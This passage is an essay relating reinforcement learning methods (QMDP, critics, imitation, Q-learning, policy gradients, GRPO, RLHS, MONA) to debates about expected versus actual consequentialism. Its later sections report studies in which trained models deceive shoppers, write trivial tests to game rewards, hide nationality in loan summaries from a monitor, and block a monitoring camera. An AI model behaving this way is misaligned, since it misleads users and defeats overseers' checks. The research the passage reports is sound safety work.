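Suppose now that Jill can order a test that costs 5 and reveals which drug is the cure. She can also put off the decision until tomorrow, which costs 1 because John goes on itching and teaches her nothing. With no discounting, her options are:

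| Plan | If A cures | If C cures | Belief value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe A | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| Prescribe C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |
| Prescribe B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Test, then prescribe the cure | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Wait a day, test, then prescribe the cure | 94 | 94 | 94 |

The test is the best choice, and it would be worth buying at any price below 20, the difference between what Jill can achieve with and without the information. A slightly unreliable test can be worth nothing. If the result were right 98 per cent of the time, the recommended drug would have an expected value of 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1000 = 78, and Jill would do better to prescribe B whatever the result. At 99 per cent, the expected value would be 89, or 84 after subtracting the cost of the test.

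Treating inquiry as an action also helps with Bob's case, where the verdict seemed to depend on whether his evidence included what a glance would have revealed. Looking at the meat was an action available to him, one that would have taken almost no effort and might have prevented an illness. So even on the evidence he already had, serving the meat without looking had a lower expected value than looking first.

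Jill's problem is easy because it is small. Feldman notes that a real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, in various doses and combinations, and would need to know the value and probability of every possible outcome of each. He concludes that expected utility is even harder to work out than actual utility, so nobody should adopt it in the hope of a more practical theory. The formal problem is hard too. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman cite proofs that no algorithm can solve every partially observable problem with an unlimited horizon, and that problems with a limited horizon are computable but still intractable.

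Engineers therefore use approximations. One of the simplest, QMDP, first works out $Q^*(s,a)$, the value of each action for an agent that can see the state and behaves optimally, and then averages over the belief state:

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a)$$

QMDP takes account of Jill's uncertainty today but assumes that it will all be gone tomorrow. Its values for the three drugs are correct, because she has nothing left to decide after prescribing one. Its value of 95 for the test is also correct, but only because this test really does remove the uncertainty. QMDP would assign the same 95 to a coin toss with a reward of −5. It values waiting at −1 + 100 = 99, because if Jill could see the state tomorrow, she would prescribe the cure. If she followed QMDP, she would therefore wait. The next day she would know no more than before, the calculation would again give 99, and she would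 wait for ever, losing 1 each day.

The mistake is to choose the best action separately in each hidden state and only then take the average. For any belief state,

$$\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_s b(s)\,\max_a Q(s,a).$$

With only the three drugs available, the left side is 80 and the right side is 100. An agent that has to act without knowing the state can achieve only the left side. QMDP uses the right side for everything after the present step. This does little harm when the agent will soon learn the state whatever it does, but when the agent has to give up reward to get information, QMDP gives it no reason to do so.

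### Uncertainty about what is good

The hidden state can also include the truth about ethics. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman propose treating the correct ethical utility function as a fact that the agent cannot observe directly but can learn about, for instance by asking people or watching what they do. One of their two test problems, Cake or Death, comes from Stuart Armstrong. An agent considers it equally likely that baking cakes is ethical and that killing people is ethical. It can bake a cake for one person, worth 1 if baking is ethical, or kill three people, worth 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong choice is worth 0. The agent can also first ask someone who knows which is ethical, without losing any reward.

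Baking at once has a belief value of 0.5 and killing at once has 1.5. Asking and then acting on the answer has a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. In Armstrong's version, the agent maximizes its current average of the possible utility functions. This average changes as the agent learns, so the agent could have a motive to avoid questions whose answers would change its goal. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman keep the goal fixed, and only the agent's estimate of it changes, so the agent cannot make its task easier by staying ignorant.

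Asking is sensible, but if nobody is available to ask, or if the penalty for asking exceeds 0.5, the same agent kills three people. The calculation uses 3 for one hypothesis and 1 for the other, with no penalty for killing people who should have been given cake.

In the other problem, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, and it does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or about the robot. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman give the long way round a value of 5.7 in either case if there is a fire. The short way through the flames is worth 6.5 if the owner cares more about the object and −11 if the owner cares more about the robot. Asking subtracts 0.5. They conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire, but this depends on what it believes. At even odds and without discounting, asking is worth −0.5 + (5.7 + 6.5)/2 = 5.6, slightly less than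 taking the long way without asking. Asking is the best option only if the robot is between 62.5 and about 97 per cent sure that its owner cares more about the object. Determining what an agent should do therefore requires its beliefs as well as a list of state values.

Averaging over moral theories, unlike averaging over drugs, also raises the problem of finding a common unit. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) considers an agent that divides its confidence between utilitarianism and a deontological theory. The obvious method is to multiply each theory's scores by the agent's confidence in it and add the results, but it is unclear what unit the scores could share when one theory's depend on how many people are harmed and the other's on how far the agent caused the harm. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on grid versions of the trolley problem, in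 which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. Multiplying all the deontological scores by ten strongly affected what the agents did, even though it did not change that theory's ranking of actions.

The numbers in Cake or Death are equally arbitrary. If we divided the pro-killing hypothesis's scores by four, killing at once would be worth 0.375 and the agent would bake instead.

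Ecoffet and Lehman's remedy, variance voting, divides each theory's values by their typical spread before weighting them by confidence. The choice of units then no longer affects the result, but the range of options does. When they added a "doomsday" option that harmed a great many people, the agents never chose it, but in many cases they stopped diverting the trolley. The new option greatly widened the spread of the utilitarian values, so dividing by that spread weakened the utilitarian preference for diverting.

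### Critics with access to hidden facts

The people who train an agent often have information that the agent will lack, such as the complete hidden state in a simulator. The policy has to work without the hidden state, but the critic is used only during training, so engineers can give it any information they have. Many have given it the hidden state in place of the agent's history of observations and actions.

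In the drug case, suppose that a simulated doctor orders the test for one patient in ten, prescribes B to the other nine, and always acts on a test result. The test does not change which drug is the cure, so a critic that receives only the identity of the cure must output the same number before and after the test. Every ten patients produce ten decisions before a test, worth 81.5 on average, and one decision after a test, worth 100, so a critic that learned the average return would output about 83.2. By this estimate, ordering the test is worth −5 + 83.2 = 78.2, less than the 80 for prescribing B, so training makes tests even rarer. A critic that also receives the doctor's history can output 100 after the test, which makes ordering the test worth −5 + 100 = 95.

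Baisero and Amato prove two general results about critics that estimate the value of a state alone. First, if a policy uses memory, the value of a state depends on which histories led to it. These histories can have any length and generally have no well-defined probability distribution, so the state value is undefined. A network trained to estimate it will still output a number, but its target shifts with the latest training data. Second, where the state value does exist, averaging it over the belief state generally doesn't give the value of the history. Two histories can leave an agent with the same beliefs but lead it to act differently. Their values then differ, although the average of the state values is the same for both.

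The formula for the belief value therefore holds only if every term refers to an agent with the same history $h$. Baisero and Amato show that a critic that receives both the history and the hidden state satisfies this condition for any policy:

$$V_\pi(h) = \sum_s b(s)\,V_\pi(h,s)$$

Such a critic introduces no bias. Its input may include the fact that drug A will kill this patient, so it outputs −1000 when Jill prescribes the drug, but it will output 100 for other patients with the same symptoms and history. The average is −450, which is the expected value given Jill's evidence. So an agent can learn evidence-relative behaviour from fact-relative scores, provided that training averages them over all the cases the agent cannot tell apart.

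Baisero and Amato conjecture that the hidden true state helps the critic because it is a convenient, if noisy, summary of a long history, so the network doesn't have to work one out. They reject the explanation that it makes the critic's judgements better informed, because the value given the history is already exactly what the theory of policy training requires. In principle, any state drawn at random from the belief state would work as well as the true one.

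The experiments compared several versions of the same learning algorithm on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each combination of settings. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent has to choose a branch at a fork and can find out which one leads to heaven only by first visiting a priest. Only agents whose critic received both history and state learned to solve these tasks. At the fork, a critic with the state alone gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, so it could not show that the visit was worthwhile. Agents trained with this critic did well in one of the eight tasks. In the others they failed completely, settled on mediocre behaviour or got worse after a promising start. The tasks were small, but the proofs do not depend on the size of the task or the network.

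### Copying a better-informed teacher

Giving a teacher information that the student lacks is more dangerous than giving it to a critic, because the student copies what the teacher does. Imitation learning trains a policy to choose as an expert would, and in a simulator the expert is often a program with access to the full state. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that a student who lacks some of the teacher's information learns the teacher's policy averaged over whatever the student cannot observe. They call the resulting difference between student and teacher the imitation gap.

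Suppose a student doctor learns from an expert who always knows which drug is the cure. For patients like John, the expert prescribes A half the time and C half the time. The student cannot tell these patients apart, so he learns to choose between A and C at random, which kills half of them. He never learns to prescribe B or order the test, because the expert never needs to. The expert's prescriptions were all correct relative to the facts, but copying them gives the student about the worst policy possible relative to his own evidence.

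In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces a row of at least three doors. The first has a reward of 1 behind it but opens only to a long code, which the agent would have to discover by trial and error. The others open freely. One of them, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and each of the rest hides −2. The best policy for an agent that doesn't know where the 2 is would be to enter the code. But the expert that the student imitates knows where the 2 is and opens that door, so the student learns to open one of the free doors at random. With four doors, this earns −2/3 on average. Further training by reinforcement does not easily correct this, since the student has to unlearn what it copied and then find the code by chance.

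In a less drastic example, the student is in a corridor with a goal at one end and can see only a few steps ahead. The sensible plan is to walk to one end and turn round if the goal is not there. The teacher always walks straight to the goal, which is on the left half the time, so a student who sees neither end learns to step left or right with equal probability. If each end is ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead, the sensible plan takes 19 steps on average and the student takes 91.

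Weihs and colleagues address this by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. An auxiliary network predicts the teacher's action from the student's observations. The student imitates the teacher where these predictions are accurate and learns from rewards where they are not. This worked better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone, or fixed combinations of the two on tasks ranging from simple grids to simulated homes.

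A more powerful network does not close the gap, because the averaging result already assumes a student that imitates as well as its information allows. The same is probably true of a language model that learns to copy answers from people who looked up the facts. If the model has no information about somebody's date of birth, perfect imitation means guessing dates in proportion to how often they occur, though it might be better to answer "I don't know".

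### The agent's own later choices

Every value discussed so far also depends on what the agent will do next. Waiting is worth 94 to a Jill who will order the test tomorrow, but much less to one who will go on waiting. Two classic learning rules treat this dependence differently. Both update the value of the action an agent has just taken towards a target, and the targets are:

- Q-learning: $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$
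- Sarsa: $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$

In Q-learning, $\max$ selects the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it, while in Sarsa $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes. Q-learning therefore estimates an action's expected return if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and Sarsa estimates it under the agent's actual behavior.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning illustrates the difference with an agent that has to walk from one end of a cliff to the other. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. To keep exploring, the agent makes a random move one time in ten. Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge, because an agent that always chose its best move would never fall. But this agent's random moves can go in any of four directions, and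 with ten squares of cliff to pass, it falls on more than a fifth of its crossings. Sarsa's value estimates include these falls, so it learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If the random moves later stop, the edge becomes the better route.

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about people. In a 1986 case by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than if he declines and the editor finds somebody else. Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to decline. This view is called actualism, which is distinct from actual consequentialism. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because he can accept and write the review, and his laziness is no excuse.

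Suppose a written review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and an unwritten review is worth 0, and the professor's record with past invitations gives him a 10 per cent chance of writing the review if he accepts. Q-learning gives accepting a value of 10, and Sarsa gives it a value of 1. If his only alternatives are "accept" and "decline", expectable consequentialism seems to favour declining, since his record is part of his evidence about what will happen if he accepts. If "accept and write the review" counts as a single alternative, it has the highest expected value, and the definition does not specify how long a course of action may be. In reinforcement learning, the designer settles this by choosing between the value under the actual policy, $V_\pi$, and the value under the best one, $V^*$.

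Q-learning's optimistic assumption about the agent's future actions is often justified. Once a Q-learner stops exploring, it takes the action it rates highest, so unlike the professor, it keeps to its plan. The assumption fails when something else also influences the next action. Ecoffet and Lehman found an example in their morally uncertain agents, where two theories have separate value functions but jointly determine the agent's actions. In one version of the trolley problem, the agent can save the people on the track by pushing a large man in front of the trolley, but it must first lie to a guard who protects him.

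Suppose five people are on the track. The utilitarian score is −1 for each person harmed, and the deontological score is −0.5 for lying and −4 for pushing. The agent has 30 per cent confidence in utilitarianism and 70 per cent in deontology and, for simplicity, adds the scores weighted by its confidence. If it learns each theory's values by Q-learning, the utilitarian value of lying is −1, on the assumption that the agent will then push the man, and the deontological value is −0.5, on the assumption that it will not. The weighted sum is −0.65, compared with −1.5 for doing nothing, so the agent lies. When it then decides whether to push, pushing scores 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−4) = −3.1 and holding back scores −1.5, so it holds back. It has lied and saved nobody, which is worse than doing nothing by deontological standards and no better by utilitarian ones.

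Researchers on multi-agent learning call this the illusion of control. It is the same mathematical error as QMDP's, with moral theories in place of hidden states. Both methods add up values that no single policy can achieve together. QMDP assumes the agent will later take the best action for each state, although it will not know the state, and separate Q-learners assume it will later take the best action for each theory, although it can take only one action at a time.

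Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the error by using Sarsa's target, so that each theory's values reflect what the agent will actually do next. In the example, the utilitarian value of lying falls to −5, the weighted sum falls to −1.85, and the agent does not lie. In their experiments, agents trained by Q-learning told the pointless lie under many combinations of confidence levels and numbers of people on the track. Agents trained with Sarsa's target did so only in rare cases, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute these exceptions to slightly unstable training.

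## How policies are learned from actual outcomes

An expected return is an average over possible outcomes, but a learner observes only one outcome each time it acts. If Jill prescribes drug A, the result is worth either 100 or −1000, although the expected value is −450. Developers train language models and many other agents with methods that score each action by the return that actually followed it. These scores approximate the expected return only when many of them are averaged.

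### From returns to a better policy

Policy gradient methods change the numbers that define a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in whichever direction raises the expected return fastest. The simplest case is a single decision. If a policy with parameters $\theta$ picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$, and $Q(a)$ is the expected return from that action, then the policy's expected return is

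$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,Q(a).$$

Its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is $\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a)\,Q(a)$. The agent cannot compute this sum, because it doesn't know $Q$. But $\nabla\pi_\theta(a)$ equals $\pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$, which turns the sum into an average over the actions the agent takes:

$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\,Q(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\,G\big]$$

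The last step replaces the expected return $Q(a)$ with the actual return $G$. This works because $Q(a)$ is the average of $G$ over all the times the agent takes action $a$. So the agent acts, receives a return, and makes the action it took more probable in proportion to that return. When the agent makes several decisions in a row, each action gets credit for all the rewards that come after it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) compares this to the fallacy of *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this".

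If all returns are positive, the rule reinforces every action the agent tries, and good actions win only because it reinforces them more. Engineers therefore subtract a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the action. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\,b = b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

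The usual baseline is the expected return $V(s)$, and the difference between the actual and expected return, $G - V(s)$, is the advantage. An action becomes more probable if the return was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. An inaccurate baseline only adds noise to these updates, but a critic's estimates can also bias them when they replace part of the return.

### Alice's bus in training

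Suppose a program repeatedly faces Alice's choice. To make accidents show up in a short calculation, let buying a ticket bring 10 with probability 0.999 and −1000 otherwise, while doing nothing brings 0. Buying has an expected value of 8.99, so it is the right act under expectable consequentialism. A policy that buys half the time has an expected return of 4.495. Relative to this baseline, a safe trip has an advantage of 5.505, a crash has −1004.495, and doing nothing has −4.495.

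Suppose the program now learns from a batch of 200 encounters, in which it buys 100 tickets. The chance of at least one crash is 9.5 per cent. If exactly one trip ends in a crash, the tickets bring 990 from the safe trips and −1000 from the crash, so buying none would have been better in this batch. The average advantage of buying is then −4.595, slightly worse than the −4.495 for doing nothing. The update therefore makes buying a little less probable, although buying is the right act.

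With smaller batches, errors are rarer but larger. Suppose the program updates after every encounter, its policy is a logistic function of a single parameter, and the step size is 0.01. One safe trip raises the probability of buying a ticket from 50 to 50.7 per cent. One crash cuts it from 50 to 0.7 per cent, after which the program seldom buys a ticket and so gathers little evidence that buying is better. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient method, limits such damage by using an objective that stops rewarding changes that move a probability far from its old value in one round.

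Over enough batches, the updates together make the policy more likely to buy. Training then arrives at the policy that expectable consequentialism recommends, although each score was based on actual consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) considers a view on which actual consequences determine whether an act is wrong and foreseeable ones determine whether the agent deserves blame. Training reverses these roles, since expected return determines which policy is best, while the correction after each act depends on its actual outcome.

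### A group average as the baseline

Many developers of language models no longer train a critic to supply the baseline. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model according to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Their average reward is the baseline, so there is no need for a learned value function, as *RM-R1* (2025) explains. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) gives the advantage of answer $i$ as

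$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of spread. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO thus estimates the expected reward afresh for each prompt, from what happened on a handful of tries.

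Dividing by the standard deviation can change which action training favours. In a group of two with different returns, the better one gets 1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between them. In the first version of the delivery example, where ice is pure chance, a trip over the footbridge does better than a trip by road four times out of five. Training on groups with one trip of each kind would therefore favour the footbridge, even though its expected return is 3.6 and the road's is 8.

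Larger groups weaken the effect, but not for rare disasters. One terrible result in a group of eight can never score below about −2.65, whether its reward is −1,000 or −1,000,000. If a bus crash were worth −20,000, buying a ticket would have an expected value of about −10, yet GRPO with groups of eight would still train the program to buy one. This does not happen when the only possible rewards are 1 and 0, as in maths with checkable answers, because the answer more likely to win also has the higher expected reward.

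### Separating skill from luck

A learner that already had the expected value of a ticket could ignore the crash. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) shows that one can split a return into parts the agent caused (skill) and parts outside its control (luck). Before Alice's program acts, its expected return is 4.495. Buying a ticket raises this to 8.99, so skill contributes 4.495. A safe arrival then adds 1.01 of good luck, or a crash adds 1008.99 of bad luck. Skill's contribution is the same however the trip ends, as an evidence-relative verdict would be. But calculating it requires the figure of 8.99, which the program has to learn from many trips, including some that crash.

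Mesnard and colleagues instead use information that becomes available afterwards. They imagine a child who plays badly in a soccer game with strangers, but her team wins because a teammate, Megan, turns out to be excellent. An ordinary baseline is set for a teammate of average strength and an even chance of winning, so the victory reinforces all the child's mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's strength would have predicted a win, so the advantage is close to zero and the child rightly learns little from the game.

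The same idea helps in the bus example if the bus would have crashed with or without the teenager, and if the program finds out about the crash even when it bought no ticket. The baseline is then 5 on safe days and −500 on crash days. Relative to that baseline, buying scores 5 or −500, and doing nothing scores −5 or 500. Two crashes among the 200 buses are now needed to push the policy in the wrong direction, and the chance of that is about 1.7 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent.

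The method compares what happened with what would have happened under the same circumstances if the agent had acted differently, which is the same comparison an actual consequentialist makes. This removes luck that affects every option equally, like Megan's talent, but not luck that makes one option worse than another. Buying a ticket still gets a terrible score on the day of a crash, because on that day it was worse than doing nothing. Here, making each verdict more fact-relative helps the learner reach the evidence-relative policy more reliably.

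The information used in hindsight must not reveal which action the agent took. If it does, the baseline can predict the action's consequences, and the advantage shrinks to zero. Mesnard and colleagues liken the result to learned helplessness, since the agent treats every outcome as chance. Their method trains one network to extract useful information from the rest of the episode and another to predict the action from that information. It penalizes the first network whenever the second predicts the action better than the policy alone would allow.

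The new method was tested on a task where an agent can pick up a key in one room, then collects ten apples in a second, and then earns a reward of 1 for opening a door if it has the key. In the hard version, the apples are worth either 1 or 10 each, at random, so luck can change the return by 90 while the key changes it by 1. An ordinary method with a critic needed around three billion steps to learn to open the door 80 per cent of the time. The new method learned to open it quickly and consistently. In the easy version, where apples are always worth 1, the two methods did equally well.

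More recently, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tested a related method on a choice between two branches of 100 steps. In one branch, the reward depends on the final action. In the other, a coin flip near the start decides the reward. With skilled play, the first branch yields twice the average reward of the second, but methods that could not carry credit back from the final step learned to choose the coin flip. Adding heavy random noise to the rewards reversed the ranking of the methods and put the new one first, because the noise is the same on both sides of a counterfactual comparison and cancels out.

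### Ratings before and after the consequences

When people's ratings of a chatbot's advice serve as the reward, the reward contains a prediction of how well the advice will turn out for whoever follows it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the chatbot can influence this prediction. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution may at first be happier with a chatbot that falsely claims a set has it than with one that admits none does. Training on ratings given at that point rewards the false claim. The problem is already present in the ratings, before a reward model learns from them or training over-optimizes against that model.

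Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing a person's conversation with a chatbot. The *foresight value* is the person's expected utility according to what they believe when the conversation ends. The *hindsight value* is their expected utility according to the probabilities of a world model, a program that predicts what will happen. If the world model is never given the conversation, the chatbot cannot raise its score by distorting those probabilities, even if they are already inaccurate. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a model simulates the person's decision and its outcome, and the rater sees the outcome before judging the chatbot's advice.

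The main experiments used a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, chose among three products, and had to ask the chatbot about features they could not see. A larger language model played the customers and also served as the world model. Buying nothing was worth 0 and buying an unsuitable product −1. A suitable product was worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. After training on immediate ratings, a chatbot based on Llama 2, a small model from 2023, had a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. When raters learned whether the product met the requirement before giving their ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model served as the world model.

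Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on another small model:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two apart until they knew what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can mislead training, but it comes from a setting where hindsight is easy, because buyers can judge the advice mostly from one fact about a television. Career advice may take decades to prove good or bad. Liang and colleagues show that stopping the simulation after $N$ steps can distort a comparison by at most $\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 6.3 after 10 steps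 and 0.09 after 50. They concede that long, complicated chains of events will need more adaptive simulations.

Luck also affects ratings made in hindsight. A rater who watches a simulated bus crash may mark down the advice to buy a ticket, however sensible it was. Averaging over many simulations can reduce this effect, but Alice's complaint still applies to any single rating.

### An overseer's forecast

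Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry that an agent can learn too much from outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits early actions with later rewards, so the agent can discover plans that no human would have thought of, including plans for cheating. The cheating is hard to notice when it takes several steps that each look harmless.

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains each action only on the reward at that step, as if $\gamma$ were 0, plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

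In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. The more of those test cases the program passed, the higher the reward. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower than the ordinarily trained model on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. Both methods used the same rewards, but MONA did not credit the test-writing step with the reward for passing.

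In another test, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

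In a third test, set on a grid, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. It could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera that monitored the hole before pushing in two boxes. The agent blocked the camera more often as training optimized over longer horizons. MONA prevented this, although poor forecasts could leave the agent unable to do the task. Even with very noisy forecasts, some intermediate horizon produced good behaviour.

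Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a proposal for curbing flattery, a single-step problem that MONA cannot prevent. But for future superhuman systems, they consider it safer to rely on forecasts and to tackle flattery by other means, such as helping overseers to tell good behaviour from bad. Their evidence against hindsight comes from another version of the loan experiment, in which they had a frozen model finish each case and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The hidden signals came back because the summarizing model learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of the text.

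The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because different things went wrong in their examples. In the shop, the outcome was a reliable measure and the customer's forecast was easy to corrupt. In the loan case, the outcome was unreliable because it rewarded discrimination, whereas someone judging the summary had no reason to approve of a gloomy tone. Before choosing between these methods, developers would need to know whether outcomes or people's judgments are more trustworthy.

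### Whose foresight the agent learns

Each of these training signals averages out to an expectation, but the probabilities come from different places:

| Training signal | What a single score reflects | Source of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Return from the environment | what happened | how often each outcome occurs in training |
| Immediate rating | the rater's prediction | the rater's beliefs after hearing the agent |
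| Simulated hindsight | one simulated outcome | the world model |
| MONA's approval | the overseer's forecast | the overseer's beliefs |

Expectable consequentialism judges an act by the evidence available to the agent. Training on returns from the environment comes closest to this, provided that outcomes are as frequent in training as the agent's evidence suggests. MONA trains an agent to do what is right given its overseer's beliefs. Suppose the delivery robot's overseer knows only that the footbridge is icy one day in five, and therefore values the footbridge at 3.6 and the road at 8. The robot can see that the yard is clear of frost, which makes the footbridge worth about 8.2. If the robot learns from the overseer's approval, it will take the road every morning, even when its own evidence favors the footbridge.

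The loss is trivial here, but it can be large. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game whose 37th move looked to top players like a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move very difficult to learn, because nobody would have approved it in advance. They accept this loss in order to exclude harmful plans that nobody understands, but in January 2025 they considered AI systems still too weak to justify it.

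An overseer may also know more than the agent. An overseer with accident statistics could score each of Alice's tickets at 8.99, so a crash would never distort what the program learns.

Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval from safest to riskiest. The most cautious overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In the main experiments, approval reflected how useful the action would be if the agent carried on. Overseers could also consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But traders in the loan case might spot the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and so bid up the approval for cheating. Simulations are riskier still, and the riskiest option is observing the real outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Even the safest option leaves the agent an incentive to mislead overseers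 about the action they are judging.

### Acts, policies and rules

Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return but corrects that policy one act at a time, which raises the question of whether training is closer to act or rule consequentialism. In the version of rule consequentialism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as most plausible, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the rules with the greatest expected good. Knoks and Slavkovik similarly propose calling an action right if it belongs to the optimal policy. On both views, whether an act is right or wrong depends on a set of rules or a policy.

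If a policy can treat every state separately, however, the distinction makes no practical difference. By the Bellman equation, the best policy takes the action with the highest optimal value in each state, so the best rule always requires the best act. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses this to link a logic of act-utilitarian duties to Markov decision processes. This match between best rule and best act resembles the collapse argument that Roff borrowed from critics of rule utilitarianism. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, presents a dilemma in which rule consequentialism either collapses or is inconsistent.

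A policy run by a neural network cannot treat every state separately, because the network uses the same weights in all of them. Suppose the delivery robot sees the yard, but its policy is too simple to distinguish clear mornings from frosty ones. The best policy it can have is then "always take the road", with an expected return of 8, compared with 3.6 for "always cross the bridge". On a clear morning, the robot will take the road even though crossing the bridge would be slightly better given its evidence. An act consequentialist would call that act wrong, while a rule consequentialist could call it right.

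Rule consequentialists have similar reasons to prefer simple rules. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a demanding moral code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it. But teaching the demanding code would take away 7 units of good, and teaching the simple code would take away only 1, so the simple code is better overall. The encyclopedia also suggests breaking ties by choosing the code closest to conventional morality, because large changes tend to have unexpected bad effects. The penalty that developers impose on language models for drifting from the original model has a similar purpose, though it applies even when there is no tie.

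Rule consequentialists also count the effects of a whole society accepting a rule, including how far people trust one another. A policy's return includes only the rewards that its designers record. A chatbot uses the same policy with millions of people, so that policy has some of the effects of a social rule, but developers usually score each conversation separately. A comforting lie may raise the score of the conversation in which it occurs. If people learn that the chatbot lies whenever lying would help, they will trust it less in all their other conversations, and the scores don't include this loss of trust.

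*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a third way of judging policies. It treats virtues as dispositions of the whole policy, acquired through practice and social feedback, and recommends testing whether these traits survive interventions instead of looking only at returns or obedience to rules. Consequentialists can focus on traits too. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls virtue consequentialism, an act is right if it stems from a state of character that maximizes good consequences. But a test of traits can also detect differences that have no consequences. If two robots get the same return and never enter a vault, the test could still show that only one of them would steal from it.

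## Whether the trained agent weighs consequences when it acts

Developers can select a policy for its expected return without building anything into it that estimates returns. Expected return is then the criterion for selecting the policy, and the agent may use a different procedure to choose its actions. A delivery robot that always takes the road may have compared it with the footbridge, or it may take the road without comparing them.

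### Three robots on the same road

In the version of the delivery problem where ice occurs purely by chance, the road is worth 8 and the footbridge 3.6. A robot can come to choose the road in at least three ways.

A *policy network* is a neural network that takes in a robot's observations and outputs a probability for each action, say 0.99 for the road and 0.01 for the footbridge. The robot does not need to compute a value for either route. If engineers used a critic to train the policy, they can delete the critic afterwards without changing how the robot behaves.

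A robot with *stored action values*, such as those Q-learning produces, looks up 8 for the road and 3.6 for the footbridge and chooses the road because its value is higher. Each value summarizes the consequences of past trips as a single total, which doesn't show whether the footbridge scores badly because of ice, a toll or a long detour.

A *planner* uses a model of its environment to predict where each route may lead, and how often. It calculates the 8 and the 3.6 before setting off.

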